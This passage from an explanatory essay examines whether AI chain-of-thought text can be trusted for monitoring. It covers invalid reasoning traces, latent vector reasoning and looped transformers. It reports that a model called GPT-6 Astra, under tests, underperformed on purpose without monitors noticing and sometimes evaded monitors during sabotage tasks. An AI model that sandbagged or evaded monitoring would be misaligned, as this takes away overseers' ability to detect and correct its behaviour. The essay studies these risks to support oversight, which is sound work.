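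Changes of mind and sudden realisations in the text were more informative. They appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. The researchers got inconsistent results on whether the text and the prediction changed at the same moment, so a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" is better evidence of uncertainty somewhere in the response than of a change at that exact point.

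### Right answers from wrong steps

If a model relies on the plain meaning of its written steps, wrong steps should usually lead to wrong answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tests this on school mathematics problems whose steps a program can check. The share of correct answers that came with invalid reasoning was 0.5 per cent for problems at depth 15, 7.5 per cent at depth 20 and 31.6 per cent at depth 23. Training for twice as long made no difference.

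A wrong step doesn't always matter, since the answer may not depend on it. But these figures are a reason not to treat a correct answer as a sign of correct reasoning. The link between the two was weakest on the deepest problems, where the argument from limited layers gives the most reason to expect a model to depend on its notes.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example included a log from A\*, a standard search algorithm, listing the squares it considered and the cost of reaching them. The researchers then trained other models on logs swapped between mazes, so the steps had nothing to do with the maze being solved. These models did about as well as those trained on correct logs, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

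The steps in the swapped logs were readable, but their plain meaning couldn't have helped. Better performance after writing a log therefore isn't evidence that the model used the log's content. Writing more tokens may help by giving the model extra positions in which to compute, whatever the tokens are. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained on correct steps ignores them, because the models with swapped logs learned to write irrelevant steps.

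Making the text easier to follow may also make it less useful to the model. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as thinking, reports that the reasoning users found easiest to understand gave lower accuracy. If this holds more widely, developers who train only for correct answers will have little reason to keep the text clear.

### GPT-6 Astra

Developers already rely on this kind of text to monitor their most capable models, but the text can become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them during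 sabotage tasks.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they measure its ability to do so, not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is consistent with the argument by Korbak and colleagues, which applies only to tasks that are too hard to do without written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit its models that don't depend on their chains of thought.

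### Keeping the notes as vectors

A model can also keep its intermediate results as vectors, an approach called latent reasoning. In Coconut (Hao et al., 2024), the model feeds the final hidden state at one position back in as the next input, without first turning it into a word. This also returns a result from the last layer to the first, so the model no longer needs text for long calculations.

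Reasoning in vectors is attractive because a vector can hold more information than a written token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 conveys at most 17 bits. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 32,768 bits, although a model is unlikely to use all of it. A vector can also keep several possible next steps open, instead of committing the model to one as a written token does.

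Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times in a single pass. If a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them four times, each token passes through 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 layers. A calculation with 100 sequential steps, which previously had to go through text, could then fit into one pass. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found such models can match standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computation.

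Kahn reports that OpenAI used this method in part of Astra, and that several safety experts worry mainly about other companies taking it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the method to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to such changes in architecture. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't attribute Astra's lower monitorability to the looping, and comparing two models can't show whether the looping contributed.

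Latent reasoning replaces words with vectors, so a reader has no plain meaning to compare with how the model uses them. A decoder like the DNC's could translate the vectors, but only into the kinds of item it was trained to decode.

Current tools for reading hidden states may not make up for this. Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Three such tools gave it no advantage over reading the transcript alone, whether or not the transcript included a chain of thought. The experiment used models that reason in text, so it doesn't show how well the tools would work on a latent reasoner, where people would depend on them more.

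Developers could measure how much readable reasoning would be lost before adopting such a design. They could train otherwise identical models that run the looped block once, twice or four times, and give them the same problems. If the models with more loops solved harder problems without writing anything down, monitors would have less to read on the tasks that were supposed to require written reasoning.
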